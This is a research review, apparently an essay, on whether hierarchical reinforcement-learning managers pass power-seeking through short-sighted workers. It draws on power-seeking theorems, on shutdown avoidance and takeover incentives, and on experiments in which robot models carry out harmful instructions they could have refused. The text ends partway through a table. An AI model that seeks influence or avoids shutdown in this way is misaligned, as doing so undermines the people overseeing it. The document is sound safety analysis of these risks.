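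We rarely have to guess a hierarchical system's reward function, though, because its designers wrote it. If the points lie behind locked doors, the best policy for that score includes fetching keys, even if most other reward functions wouldn't favor it. The first premise therefore rests more securely on the particular task than on the theorem, but this makes it a claim about particular tasks. For example, in a maze with no doors, fuel or off switch, a far-sighted manager has little influence to gather.

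Gallow, another philosopher, doubts that power is among the aims that most agents share. According to Thorstad, Gallow's formal work finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options, but Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close options off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He also suspects that some definitions of "power" make the claim true by stipulation. If the word means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then power is obviously useful and the claim is uninteresting.

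Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers the charge of triviality but concedes much else. He replaces the discounted rewards with decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events occur, and each path ends in an outcome. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Suppose an agent's final goals are randomly generated. If one branch offers everything the other does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If that branch widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, provided that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney replies to Gallow that these results also show when agents will give something up for power. In the second case, any such agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position. He thinks that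 survival, information and all-purpose resources such as money or energy roughly fit the definitions, though he calls the link to resources more tenuous because it requires much idealisation.

He concedes that real options are seldom so easy to compare, and he proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose his example has ten possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that finds only one outcome bad prefers the first branch, because it can rule that outcome out, while the second branch leaves a 1/12 chance of it. An agent that finds only one outcome good prefers the second branch, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of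 1/9. Ranking either branch as more powerful would therefore fail to predict one of the two agents' choices.

Managers differ in the same way. A manager that earns points only at a single exit needs whatever makes that exit reachable, while one that loses points only in collisions needs room to manoeuvre. Both gather influence, but knowing only that a manager is far-sighted won't tell you which subgoals it will choose. Tarsney expects the prediction that an agent will seek power to be more reliable when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome it likes, and less reliable in a world of many powerful agents where seeking power uses up resources and is risky.

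### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues prove their results only for optimal policies in environments with finitely many states. Trained managers are rarely optimal, and they often observe only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues acknowledged both limits and expected their main conclusions to generalise.

Turner and his co-author Tadepalli tried to show that they do in a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which considers decision procedures that range from optimal to random and includes choices informed by learning. If someone can redirect a procedure towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as its reward function, the argument from swapping rewards works without assuming that the procedure finds the best policy. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022),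 adds that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. Training a manager on a chosen reward is an attempt to redirect it, so this result fits hierarchical systems better than the original one. But it still relies on counting parameter settings, so Thorstad's doubts about counting apply to it as well.

In the thesis, Turner predicted from this work that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He still likes the mathematics, but he now thinks optimal policies are a misleading model for AI alignment. He also thinks the first paper was wrong to treat reward as what a trained agent is trying to get. Reward adjusts a network during training, and the network may end up pursuing something else that happened to go along with reward.

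This correction affects explanations of a manager's behaviour more than the behaviour itself. Suppose training has repeatedly reinforced choosing the storeroom as a subgoal because points followed. The manager may now favour storerooms whether or not anything in its network represents points, and it may go on favouring them where they lead to no points. Influence, as defined here, depends on which states the system brings about, so such a manager gathers it either way. But the correction does remove the guarantee that the manager will find ways of gathering influence that its training never reinforced, which an optimal policy would find by definition.

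Krakovna and Kramar extended the argument to trained agents in 2023, in one of the follow-ups that Thorstad lists. They assume that a trained agent has some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training, and argue that it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Restricting the argument to such goals rules out many of the arbitrary rearrangements Thorstad objects to. The argument still assumes that the trained network has a goal and pursues it competently.

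This evidence supports a limited form of the premise. A competent manager trained on long-run reward will tend to choose subgoals that gather influence when influence increases the reward it can get from its task within its horizon. The theorems make it reasonable to expect this in many tasks, especially those with irreversible choices. They don't support the claim that far-sighted managers gather influence without limit or in every task.

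### Whether managers will be far-sighted

Even this limited form presupposes a manager with a long horizon. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the POWER paper who now leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, has questioned whether training will produce such horizons. In an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, published in June 2026, he discussed the worry that developers might accidentally train AI systems to deceive them. He agreed that this could easily happen. But he expected reinforcement learning to cover "a week or a month at most", not a year. The default prediction, in his view, is a system that exploits whatever raises its score within that span. An ambitious aim such as taking over the world needs a much longer horizon to motivate it. (The episode's write-up by Wiblin, the interviewer, shortens the span to "a week at most", and readers often repeat that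 version as Shah's words.)

Shah was talking about AI systems in general, but his reasoning applies directly to managers. If a manager's training counts nothing after the first week, the manager is strictly myopic about the second week, just as a worker can be strictly myopic about the next command. Its training would reward fetching keys on Monday that are useful on Thursday, but not gaining control that is useful only next year. Shah's argument therefore leaves intact the premise that a far-sighted policy tends to gather influence within the span its training counts, but removes the reason to expect this beyond that span.

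He doesn't claim that the limit is reliable. A system that learned to deceive on short tasks might carry the habit over to long ones, and he knows of no argument that rules this out. The habit of gathering influence could carry over in the same way. A manager that has learned to secure fuel and open routes because they earn reward within the hour will also have secured them for the following day, even without a longer aim. The span may also lengthen. In July 2026 OpenAI described models that may act on their own for days or weeks, though a system's training doesn't necessarily count reward over the whole time it runs.

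A week would be a very long horizon for the hierarchical systems that researchers have built. In the ant mazes, Director's manager has a horizon of about 16 seconds, and a week is nearly 40,000 times as long. Experiments with such managers can show whether influence-gathering passes through a worker, but the influence only has to be useful within seconds. Hierarchy also lengthens the horizon, because the manager discounts only once per command. If designers adopt it to make month-long or year-long training practical, they will weaken Shah's reason for expecting short-term aims.

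## How short commands add up to long plans

A far-sighted manager may have good reason to gather influence, but it can act only through commands that last a few steps each. The second premise of the pass-through argument is that the manager can still carry out a long plan by dividing it into pieces that the worker can finish. This is easiest to follow in a small deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

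### A key, a gate and three commands

An agent stands at a junction. A one-way door on the left leads to a single reward of 1 at step 3, and the agent can never come back. A key lies 8 steps to the right, and 16 steps beyond it is a gate that only the key opens. Picking up the key gives no reward, but the agent can reach the gate at step 24 and from then on receives a reward of 1 at every step, forever.

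A flat agent that counts only the next 8 steps scores the left route at 1 and the right route at 0. It goes through the one-way door and can't go back to take the other route.

A manager with a γ of 0.99 multiplies a reward t steps away by 0.99ᵗ. The left route is worth about 0.97 (0.99³), and the right route is worth about 78.6 (0.99²⁴/(1 − 0.99)). If each command lasts 8 steps, the manager can get the larger prize as follows.

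| Command | Steps | Target | Worker's reward on arrival | Reward from the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | The key | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 to 16 | A spot halfway from the key to the gate | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 to 24 | The gate | 1 | 1, at step 24 |

After that, the manager only has to keep telling the worker to stay where it is.

The worker in this example can be strictly myopic, ignoring any reward that comes after its current command ends. Each target is exactly 8 steps away, so the worker receives the reward for arriving before then. It never needs to represent the prize, and it earns the same reward for fetching the key as for walking to a bare spot in the corridor. But the manager has to divide the whole task into these short commands. If its first command were "reach the gate", a strictly myopic worker rewarded only on arrival would have no incentive to set out.

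A flat agent could also choose the gate if it discounted gradually instead of ignoring everything after step 8.

| Flat agent's γ | Effective horizon in steps | Value of the door | Value of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.86 | 5.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.97 | 78.6 |

The gate becomes the better choice at a γ of about 0.90, an effective horizon of only 10 steps, because the prize is so large. Steep discounting therefore limits the worker less than a hard cut-off does, and the manager makes the most difference when the worker's objective stops at the end of the command.

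*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives a harsher example of how a hard cut-off affects a flat learner. At each state in a chain, an agent chooses between a greedy action with a reward of 1 and a patient action with no reward. A single greedy action sets a flag, and if the flag is set at the end of the chain, the agent receives a large penalty. With nine choices and a penalty of 100, an agent that is always greedy ends with −91, while one that is always patient ends with 0. A learner whose score leaves out the final step still prefers the greedy action, however large the penalty.

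Nidadala and Guthi count hierarchical methods among those that shorten the horizon, but their proofs cover only learners whose decisions depend on short segments alone, so they don't cover a manager whose return includes the penalty. Such a manager can command "reach the eighth state with the flag unset", and a worker rewarded only for reaching the subgoal will pass up the points on the way. A worker that also receives the environment's reward, like the one in feudal networks, would have an incentive to take those points and to go through the one-way door in the first example. Hiding the task reward from the worker can therefore help the manager carry out a long plan.

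### Cutting any plan

The same cutting works for any plan in a deterministic world. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the states that some policy would pass through, however far-sighted that policy is. The manager takes every k-th state as a subgoal, so it commands sₖ, then s₂ₖ, then s₃ₖ. Each target is at most k steps from the one before, because the original policy covers the distance in k steps. If the worker reaches sₖ on time, it starts the next command exactly where the original policy would be, and the same reasoning applies again. The manager can therefore bring about any state that a flat policy could, using only commands of k steps. (If the plan's length isn't a multiple of k, the last command is shorter.)

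The argument holds only if the worker can reach any state within k steps of its position and the manager can specify the states in question. For example, a manager that can specify only a location can't direct the worker to reach the gate with the key rather than without it.

The third requirement is that the worker can stay put when it reaches a state early, or that the manager can issue its next command early. For example, a plan may take 8 steps to reach a state that is only 5 steps away. A worker that takes the short way arrives with 3 steps left, and without either option it may drift somewhere else before the next command arrives.

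Cutting a long plan into subgoals doesn't preserve the rewards collected between them. Suppose two paths of 8 steps lead to the key, and one crosses a hot floor that takes away 5 points. A worker rewarded only for reaching the key earns the same on either path, so it may cross the hot floor. The manager can fix this by placing an extra subgoal on the safe path, but only if its commands can be shorter than 8 steps.

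This gap affects the score more than long-run influence. In a Markov decision process, earlier events can affect the future only through the present state. If the subgoal specifies the whole state, including a working door, a worker that jams the door on its way hasn't reached the subgoal. The worker can reach its subgoal and still leave lasting side effects the manager didn't specify only when the subgoal describes just part of the state, as it does in most real systems.

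The argument also shows only that a suitable series of commands exists. The manager still has to find it.

### Subgoals within k steps

Zhang, Guo and colleagues applied the same idea to a practical problem in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A manager that can choose any state as a subgoal has an enormous number of options, most of them useless because the worker can't reach them before the next command. They asked whether the manager loses anything if it can choose only nearby states, and extended their answer in *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

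Nearness here is measured by the shortest transition distance, d(s, s′), which is the smallest expected number of steps from s to s′ under any policy. In a deterministic world, this is the length of the shortest route. It can differ greatly from distance on a map, since two points on either side of a wall may be close together on the map but fifty steps apart. It also depends on direction. The space behind the one-way door is at most 3 steps from the junction, but there is no way back to the junction from there.

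The k-step adjacent region of a state is the set of subgoals whose distance from it is at most k:

G(s, k) = {g : d(s, g) ≤ k}

With k at 8, the region around the junction includes the key but not the gate, which is 24 steps away.

Their Lemma 1 concerns an optimal worker, which always takes a shortest route to its subgoal. If the manager names a subgoal g at least k steps away in a deterministic world, some substitute inside the k-step region makes the worker take the same k actions. That substitute is the state the worker reaches after k steps on its route to g. Those k steps must be a shortest route to the substitute, because any quicker way there would also shorten the trip to g, so a worker heading for the substitute takes the same steps.

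Theorem 1 applies this to a whole series of commands. If the best manager replaces every distant subgoal with its nearby substitute, the worker takes the same actions, passes through the same states and collects the same rewards. Restricting the manager to subgoals within k steps therefore doesn't reduce the total reward it can achieve.

The proof does not account for ties. If two routes to the substitute are equally short, the worker might take one when heading for g and the other when heading for the substitute. It would be in the same place after k steps, but it might have collected different rewards on the way. The theorem holds exactly, provided the worker breaks ties consistently.

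The theorem also compares the restricted manager only with the best unrestricted manager of the same kind of worker, so a flat policy could still score higher by leaving the shortest route to pick up a coin.

For the question of worker myopia, the theorem's main use is that it removes the need for a worker that looks past its command. The optimal worker in the proof can find its way to a subgoal at any distance. Once the manager names only subgoals within k steps, that ability is idle, and a strictly myopic worker that takes the shortest route to anything in range would do just as well. The theorem suggests that the extra foresight of the workers in feudal networks, HIRO and Director is a convenience for the manager, at least in deterministic worlds. (When outcomes depend on chance, Zhang and colleagues can only put an upper bound on the loss.)

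Zhang and colleagues assume that every state can be reached from every other, so that no subgoal is impossible. This excludes irreversible events, such as going through a one-way door, breaking a key in a lock, or being shut down, which matter most for influence. If an agent can always return to where it was, states hardly differ in POWER when γ is close to 1. Taken strictly, then, the theorem applies to worlds where a very patient manager has little lasting influence to gain.

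But the proof of the lemma uses only part of this assumption, that there is a route from the current state to the subgoal. It doesn't need a route back, so the result also holds in worlds with irreversible actions, as long as the manager never names a state it can no longer reach. The key-and-gate example is one such case.

### The manager's own decision process

From the manager's side, a command is a single action, which leads to a new state k steps later with some reward collected in between. If the worker's policy is fixed, this is a Markov decision process in its own right, in which the actions are subgoals and the worker's behaviour is part of how the world responds. The value of a subgoal g in state s is

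Q(s, g) = R + γᵏV(sₖ)

where R is the discounted reward collected during the command and V(sₖ) is the value of the state in which the command ends. The manager's discount factor per command is therefore γᵏ. For a γ of 0.99 and commands of 8 steps, this is about 0.92, which gives an effective horizon of about 13 commands, or 104 steps. The manager sees as far as a flat agent with the same γ would, but it covers the distance in 13 decisions.

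*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) trains a manager with an update of this form. Zhang and colleagues instead apply the manager's γ only once per command, as Director does, which makes the manager even more far-sighted. In the key-and-gate example, a manager that multiplies by 0.99 once per command and adds up the rewards within each command values the door at 1 and the gate at about 777, whereas exact discounting made the gate worth 81 times as much as the door.

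In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) build a hierarchy out of such processes. In their system, Hierarchical Actor-Critic, each level chooses a state for the level below to reach, and the level below gets at most H attempts. Each level has its own decision process, which treats all the lower levels as part of its environment. In their three-level robots H is 10, so each level only has to learn sequences of up to 10 decisions, while the robot can carry out a plan of up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 actions. The three-level agents beat the two-level agents in every task Levy and colleagues tried, and the two-level agents beat the flat ones.

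The results about far-sighted policies and POWER can apply to the manager because it faces an ordinary decision process, and the results don't require actions to be small movements. But their conditions have to hold in the manager's process, which may differ from the underlying world. In the earlier example with a shutdown exit and two rooms, most reward functions favoured the room on the right. If the worker can't turn the handle of the right-hand door, the manager's process doesn't contain that room, and the comparison has a different result.

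The theorems also require a reward attached to each state, but the total reward a manager receives for a command can depend on the route between two states. Zhang and colleagues assume in part of their analysis that this total depends only on where the command starts and ends. They call the assumption natural, but it would fail if there were rewards or penalties between subgoals, such as coins or hot floors.

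### Long tasks from short segments

A process with fewer decisions is also easier to learn from. Most reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of a state from the estimated value of the next one, so errors build up along the chain. Park and colleagues isolated this effect with a combination lock, a line of states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared a learner that looks one step ahead in each update with one that looks 64 steps ahead and so needs only 1/64 as many links. As they lengthened the lock from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step learner's performance fell faster and its value estimates were much less accurate. Neither learner was hierarchical, so the benefit comes from the longer links and doesn't require a worker.

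Park and colleagues then tested simulated robots on four tasks: rearranging eight cubes, two versions of a button puzzle, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. All the agents learned offline, from a fixed dataset of up to a billion recorded steps. None of the four standard flat methods could solve every task, and they all failed completely with the cubes. Making the models up to 35 times larger didn't fix this. The team's own hierarchical method, SHARSA, was the only one to make real progress on every task, counting a variant that also gives the worker a value function, but no method mastered all four tasks.

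SHARSA's worker is unusually good evidence for the second premise. It learns by imitation: given a recorded state and the state n steps later, it learns to reproduce the action recorded at the first state. Nothing after the n-th step enters its training, so it is strictly myopic, unlike the workers in HIRO and Director. The recordings also contain little long-range purpose to imitate, because they come from scripts that wandered through the maze, moved random cubes and pressed random buttons. When SHARSA acts, the manager samples several possible subgoals and passes the one with the highest estimated value to the worker. The direction of a long task therefore comes mainly from the manager's choices. Unlike the standard loop, SHARSA picks a new subgoal at every step, so the manager can correct the worker's course long before n steps have passed.

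### How managers learn the worker's reach

According to the theorem, nearby subgoals are enough, but a manager starts out with no measure of what is near. The decision process it learns from also keeps changing, because the worker is still learning too, and a command that fails early in training may succeed later.

Levy and colleagues deal with the changing worker by changing the subgoals stored in the manager's training data. If the manager set state A as the subgoal and the worker ended up in state B, the system stores the episode as though B had been the subgoal. The manager then learns what its commands would achieve with a competent worker. This applies the cutting argument to training, since the stored subgoals are states at most H steps apart on a path that the agent travelled.

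On its own, the method stores only subgoals that are within reach, so the manager never learns that distant ones fail and may come to overrate them. Hierarchical Actor-Critic therefore tests about 30 per cent of its subgoals. In a test, the worker follows its current policy without the random variation it normally uses to explore. If it misses the subgoal, the manager receives a reward of −H. An ordinary command that doesn't finish the task earns a reward of −1, so with H at 10, a failed test carries the same penalty as ten of these commands.

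When Levy and colleagues removed the tests, the managers always learned to set subgoals that the level below couldn't reach in H actions. When they instead penalised every miss, including those caused by the worker's exploration, performance also dropped. They suggest that such managers learn to set subgoals that are too close, and so need a long series of them. The version with tests clearly outperformed both.

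Zhang and colleagues replace the penalty with a learned map of which states are near each other. Their system, HRAC, records which pairs of states have occurred within k steps of each other on any path so far, then trains a network to place those pairs close together and all other pairs further apart. When the manager chooses a subgoal outside the permitted radius, an extra term in its training, the adjacency loss, pushes the subgoal back towards that radius. Unlike a penalty, which only marks a subgoal as bad, the adjacency loss also gives the direction in which to move it.

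One of their tests resembles the key-and-gate example. In Key-Chest, an agent on a 13-by-17 grid has to fetch a key and then open a chest. Each command lasts 10 steps, and at each step there is a one-in-four chance that a random action replaces the agent's own. HRAC learned faster and finished with a higher score than HIRO and three other hierarchical methods. HIRO, which limits only the straight-line distance to a subgoal, matched HRAC in a plain maze with frequent rewards but did much worse in Key-Chest. In tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, HRAC beat all the alternatives. It also did better than a version of itself that used a penalty in place of the adjacency loss, and about as well as a version with a perfect map.

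Key-Chest shows a manager guiding a worker through a plan to fetch a key and then use it on a chest, with subgoals that specify only locations. The agent picks up the key by moving to the right square. The task is only a partial test of foresight, because reaching the key earns a reward of 1 and reaching the chest earns 5, so a manager could learn to fetch the key just for its immediate reward.

A worker may be able to reach a subgoal but not do so reliably. Srivastava and Jerath's S3 adds a measure of reliability to HRAC. An additional network predicts the range of places where the worker could end up after a given command, and the manager loses reward for choosing subgoals with a wide range. Srivastava and Jerath designed this penalty to speed up learning without changing which manager policy is best.

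They tested it on tasks with irreversible steps, which Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not cover. In Ant Fall, the robot has to push a block into a gap and use it as a bridge, and if it misplaces the block, it can no longer succeed. In Ant Push, it has to move a block out of the way, and pushing from the wrong side permanently blocks its path to the goal. The success rates below are averages over five training runs, with standard errors.

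| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37% ± 5 | 6% ± 6 | 0% |
| Ant Push | 19% ± 11 | 13% ± 10 | 18% ± 18 |
| Ant Maze | 83% ± 2 | 79% ± 7 | 83% ± 4 |

The methods differ clearly only in Ant Fall. In Ant Push, the errors are too large to rank them, and HRAC's average equals its standard error, as it would if four of the five runs scored zero. In the maze, where mistakes are easy to undo, all three do about equally well.

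Of these experiments, Ant Fall comes closest to the kind of plan described in the pass-through argument. The robot has to make a lasting change to its surroundings so that it can do something else later, and S3's manager arranges this through 10-step commands. It succeeds in little more than a third of attempts, so the existence of a plan made of short commands doesn't necessarily mean that a manager can reliably find it and carry it out.

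## Whether a worker treats a resource-gathering command differently from any other

The third premise of the pass-through argument is that a worker carries out a resource-gathering command as it would any other. In Ant Fall, for example, the worker earns reward for getting closer to a target when the robot pushes its block into the gap, and the resulting bridge is useful only to later commands. The premise follows almost directly if the worker's only reward is its subgoal reward. It is harder to judge for workers that have other rewards or knowledge from earlier training.

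### What the worker's reward depends on

The reward for HIRO's worker is minus the distance between its state and its target. For example, a state might consist of three numbers: a robot's position east and north in metres, and a 1 if it holds the key or a 0 if it doesn't. The robot starts at (0, 0, 0). The target for "hold the key" is (4, 3, 1) and the target for "stand by the wall" is (−4, 3, 0), so both places are 5 metres away. The starting reward is about −5.1 for the key and −5 for the wall, a slight difference that arises because the third number also has to change for the key. Both rewards would be the same if every door were already unlocked and the key were useless.

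The choice of units affects this reward more than the command's purpose does. If positions are measured in centimetres, a robot that starts 500 units from its target and ends up standing over the key without picking it up is only 1 unit short, so a worker might learn to walk there and leave the key on the floor. That would make "hold the key" a harder command to get right, whatever the key is for.

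The same holds if the worker earns 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. Discounting makes a distant subgoal worth less than a near one, regardless of what is there, but this doesn't steer the worker away from it, because the worker never chooses between subgoals. It learns only to choose between actions under the command it has.

How difficult a command is also depends on how much the worker has practiced it. Hafner and colleagues warn that a goal-conditioned worker may drift back to the common states on which it has trained most, which is one reason they gave Director's manager a bonus for novelty. A worker could therefore be bad at fetching a rare resource because it has seldom done so. But this inexperience offers little lasting protection, since a manager that keeps ordering the worker to fetch the key also gives it practice at doing so.

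In 1992, Dayan and Hinton had already described sub-managers that follow commands without understanding them. In their account, a command's only meaning to a sub-manager is its effect on the sub-manager's choices. They compared the system to a rat's mind made of "a hierarchy of little Skinners", after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards shape behaviour.

Feudal networks are also designed to keep the worker from ignoring the manager's commands. The worker computes a list of 16 numbers for each possible action, and the network turns the manager's recent goals into another list of 16. Multiplying the two lists gives the action's score. Vezhnevets and colleagues left out the constant term that would have let the network turn every goal into the same list, so the manager's goals always have some influence on the action. The worker still has to learn from its rewards to follow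 those goals.

### Resources, control and survival

At least three kinds of subgoal increase a system's long-run influence. Some gather resources the system can use later, such as keys, fuel or wood. Others give it control over part of its environment, for example by opening a door or moving a block. A third kind keeps the system going, for example by recharging a battery or hiding from an enemy.

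A worker rewarded only for closeness to the subgoal treats the first two kinds like any other change of state. Survival can differ. Schiewer and colleagues' workers avoided ending the episode so that they could keep collecting reward. This is an exception to the premise that a worker treats all commands alike, but it weakens the hope that a short-sighted worker makes the system safer, because the worker's own reward favours keeping the system running.

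### Subgoals that managers learned in games

The clearest examples of managers choosing such subgoals come from video games, where the consequences are harmless.

Vezhnevets and colleagues examined which subgoals their manager had learned for the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. For each goal it issued, they found the later moment when the movement since the goal was issued best matched the goal's direction. The moments that came up repeatedly corresponded to useful places in the room, including the ladder and the key. Kulkarni and colleagues had earlier chosen roughly the same two places by hand as subgoals for their own agent. The feudal system learned to take the key and open a door in fewer than 200 million observations. The flat agent needed more than 300 million and then made no further progress until about 900 million.

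The key is a resource in the ordinary sense, but picking it up also earns the first points in the game, so a fairly short-sighted manager could learn to tell the worker to fetch it for those points alone. Reaching the ladder earns no points, which makes it a clearer example of a subgoal chosen for what it leads to, although a ladder is more a route than a resource. The worker in this system also received the game's points, so it was rewarded for fetching the key whether or not the manager commanded it.

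In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for oxygen. Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded goals that the manager issued during play, gave the worker one of them for a whole episode, and mapped where the submarine went. Different goals sent it to different parts of the screen, and one made it swim up for air. But this worker also earned points that depended on staying alive. A flat agent with a γ of 0.95 did best on this game, and Vezhnevets and colleagues concluded that long-term credit assignment probably isn't important there. The submarine's surfacing can therefore be explained without a far-sighted manager.

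Dilokthanakul, Kaplanis and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, made control itself the subgoal. They started from the hypothesis that an agent benefits in many tasks from being able to control features of its environment. Every 100 steps their manager, which they call a meta-controller, names one feature, and the worker earns reward for making that feature change. In one version the feature is one of 36 patches of the screen. The worker's reward is then

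r = 0.05 × (change in the chosen patch) / (change in the whole screen)

where the changes are squared differences between one frame and the next. In the other version, the feature is one of 32 sets of detectors inside the agent's own vision network. One of these responded along the path to the key in Montezuma's Revenge, and another responded when the character picked up a sword, so orders to change those features encouraged the worker to collect the objects.

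Control here means only making something change. In the screen-patch version, the character moved to the chosen patch and jumped around in it, which earns reward but gives the system no new options. The evidence about the manager is also weaker than it first appeared. In a November 2017 update, Dilokthanakul and colleagues reported that a flat agent with the same mixture of rewards did as well in Montezuma's Revenge as the hierarchical one, and that the manager's decisions did not seem to contribute much.

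Director is better evidence because its standard worker receives only the goal reward. Its world model can also turn the manager's goals back into images, so a person can look at what the manager ordered. Hafner and colleagues did this for Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fends off monsters. The manager's goals included:

- higher counts of wood and stone in the inventory display at the bottom of the screen
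- wooden tools, including a pickaxe and a sword
- a cave in which to find stone and coal
- at nightfall, a small cave or island on which to hide from monsters.

The inventory counts and tools are resources, and the hiding places serve survival. Hafner and colleagues describe the worker as following the orders for wood and tools, and its reward was the same similarity score it earned for adopting a walking posture in another task. These examples fit the third premise well. In Pong, the manager ordered a higher number on the score display, and the worker produced it by outplaying its opponent.

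These examples are also limited because they come from particular episodes and the researchers themselves described what each goal meant. Crafter awards points the first time in an episode that a player collects wood or makes a pickaxe, so some of these orders would have earned points immediately. Any further wood is useful mainly for making things later, but the images can't show whether the manager chose these goals for the immediate points or for their later use.

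None of these experiments tested safety, and Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that Director makes no direct attempt to prevent harm. A proper test of the premise would compare how often the worker reaches each subgoal in pairs that are equally far away and equally well practised, where only one of the two opens up later options. If the argument from the reward is right, a worker like Director's should do equally well on both. The game studies did not make this comparison.

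### Workers with other rewards

A worker that also receives the environment's reward can treat a resource differently from other subgoals. In one sequence from Montezuma's Revenge, the manager in Dilokthanakul and colleagues' agent chose a patch of the screen covering the ladder, and the character went there. The manager then chose a different patch, but the worker collected the key instead of following the new command.

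The reward sizes make this unsurprising. The best results came from a worker whose reward put three quarters of the weight on the game's points and one quarter on the subgoal. Dilokthanakul and colleagues capped any single game reward at 1, so the key was worth 0.75 to that worker. Perfect obedience earned at most 0.0125 per step, so taking the key was worth as much as 60 such steps, before discounting.

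Dilokthanakul and colleagues saw this as an advantage because the agent did not depend entirely on the manager. Dayan and Hinton had made a similar point about information hiding. A sub-manager that knew the higher-level task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager, but giving every sub-manager that knowledge would defeat the purpose of dividing up the problem.

This is an exception to the pass-through argument, but it doesn't support the safety hope, because the worker disobeyed to gather a resource it hadn't just been told to gather. Environment reward would discourage the worker from gathering the resource only when doing so lowered the score. In those cases the manager, which learns from the same score, would have less reason to order it.

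A worker with its own penalties can avoid actions that the manager's reward doesn't discourage. Suppose the worker gets 1 point for entering the storeroom and loses 2 for forcing a door. If the door is locked and there is no other way in, it does best by staying outside and scoring 0. If it already has the key from an earlier command, it goes in and scores 1. The penalty rules out forcing the door but doesn't restrict why the manager sends the worker in, so the manager can still gather resources by any means that avoids the penalty.

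In their robotics paper *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite SafeVLA as an example of training with explicit safety constraints. They note that such work mainly addresses risks in how a robot carries out a task, and doesn't directly test whether the robot should refuse a task it can do.

### Executors that could recognise harm

The workers discussed so far learned only from their own environments. Many newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements. Engineers usually build a VLA by training an existing image-and-text model further on robot data. Such a worker might have learned from text that knives are dangerous to babies, so it could in principle treat a harmful command differently.

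The experiments on these models replace the manager's subgoal with a person's instruction, so they aren't direct tests of a manager and a worker. They also test harmful commands rather than resource-gathering ones. But some use the kind of matched comparison that the game studies lack.

In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) changed only the reason given for a task, keeping the task, objects and scene the same. In a simulated kitchen, the instruction might be to put cream cheese in a bowl, either for a harmless reason or to make a dog sick. They stated each harmful reason at three levels of bluntness. The VLA π0.5 completed 97.1 per cent of tasks with a harmless reason and between 95.4 and 96.6 per cent of tasks with a harmful one. π0.5 outputs only actions, so it cannot refuse in words, and the stated purpose made practically no difference to its actions.

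A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of the 560 runs in which the instruction included a reason, even when the reason was harmless. Its training had paired each task with one fixed sentence, and the extra words made it fail. A low rate of harmful actions is therefore weak evidence of refusal unless the same model succeeds at a matching harmless task.

To test whether the models registered the harm internally, Karne and Balaji also trained a simple classifier to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones using each network's internal activity. The classifier worked almost perfectly before the models' robot training and less well afterwards, especially where the instruction only implied the harm. Karne and Balaji caution that the information may survive in a form that such a classifier can't detect, and that the classifier may have relied partly on particular words. Even so, π0.5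 retained some usable information about harm that had no visible effect on what it did.

The HazardArena experiments varied the objects instead of the reasons. Chen and colleagues built pairs of tasks that need much the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a hot stove. They trained four VLAs on the safe tasks alone. As the models got better at those, they also got better at the hazardous ones, which they had never practised. With π0 on a real robot arm, the average success rate was 46.0 per cent for safe instructions and 39.6 per cent for hazardous ones. (The researchers used harmless stand-ins, such as a soft mannequin for a baby.)

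They then trained the model again with an equal number of refusal demonstrations added, in which the robot approaches the objects but returns to its resting position before doing anything dangerous. On the real arm, completed hazards fell to 0.4 per cent, while success on the safe tasks was 47.4 per cent. This is the strongest evidence here that an executor can learn to treat some commands differently and remain useful. In simulation, however, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs that looked and sounded alike, so the model seems to have learned to recognise surface features more than to judge consequences.

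To refuse a command, a robot must also be able to do nothing, which isn't automatic. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six trained models with empty, meaningless and impossible instructions. In two of them, the instruction determined which task the robot carried out but not whether it started to move. Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) adds that a robot may need to stop partway through a task, and that the right way to stop depends on what it is doing.

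### When models that refuse in text control a robot

General-purpose language models are already trained to refuse some requests, and some can control a robot directly. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven of these models five hazardous tasks, such as stabbing a doll or putting a can of compressed air on a burner. They kept the models and tasks the same but changed how the models interacted with the world. The refusal rates in simulation were as follows.

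| What the model does | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Gives a user step-by-step instructions in text | 73% |
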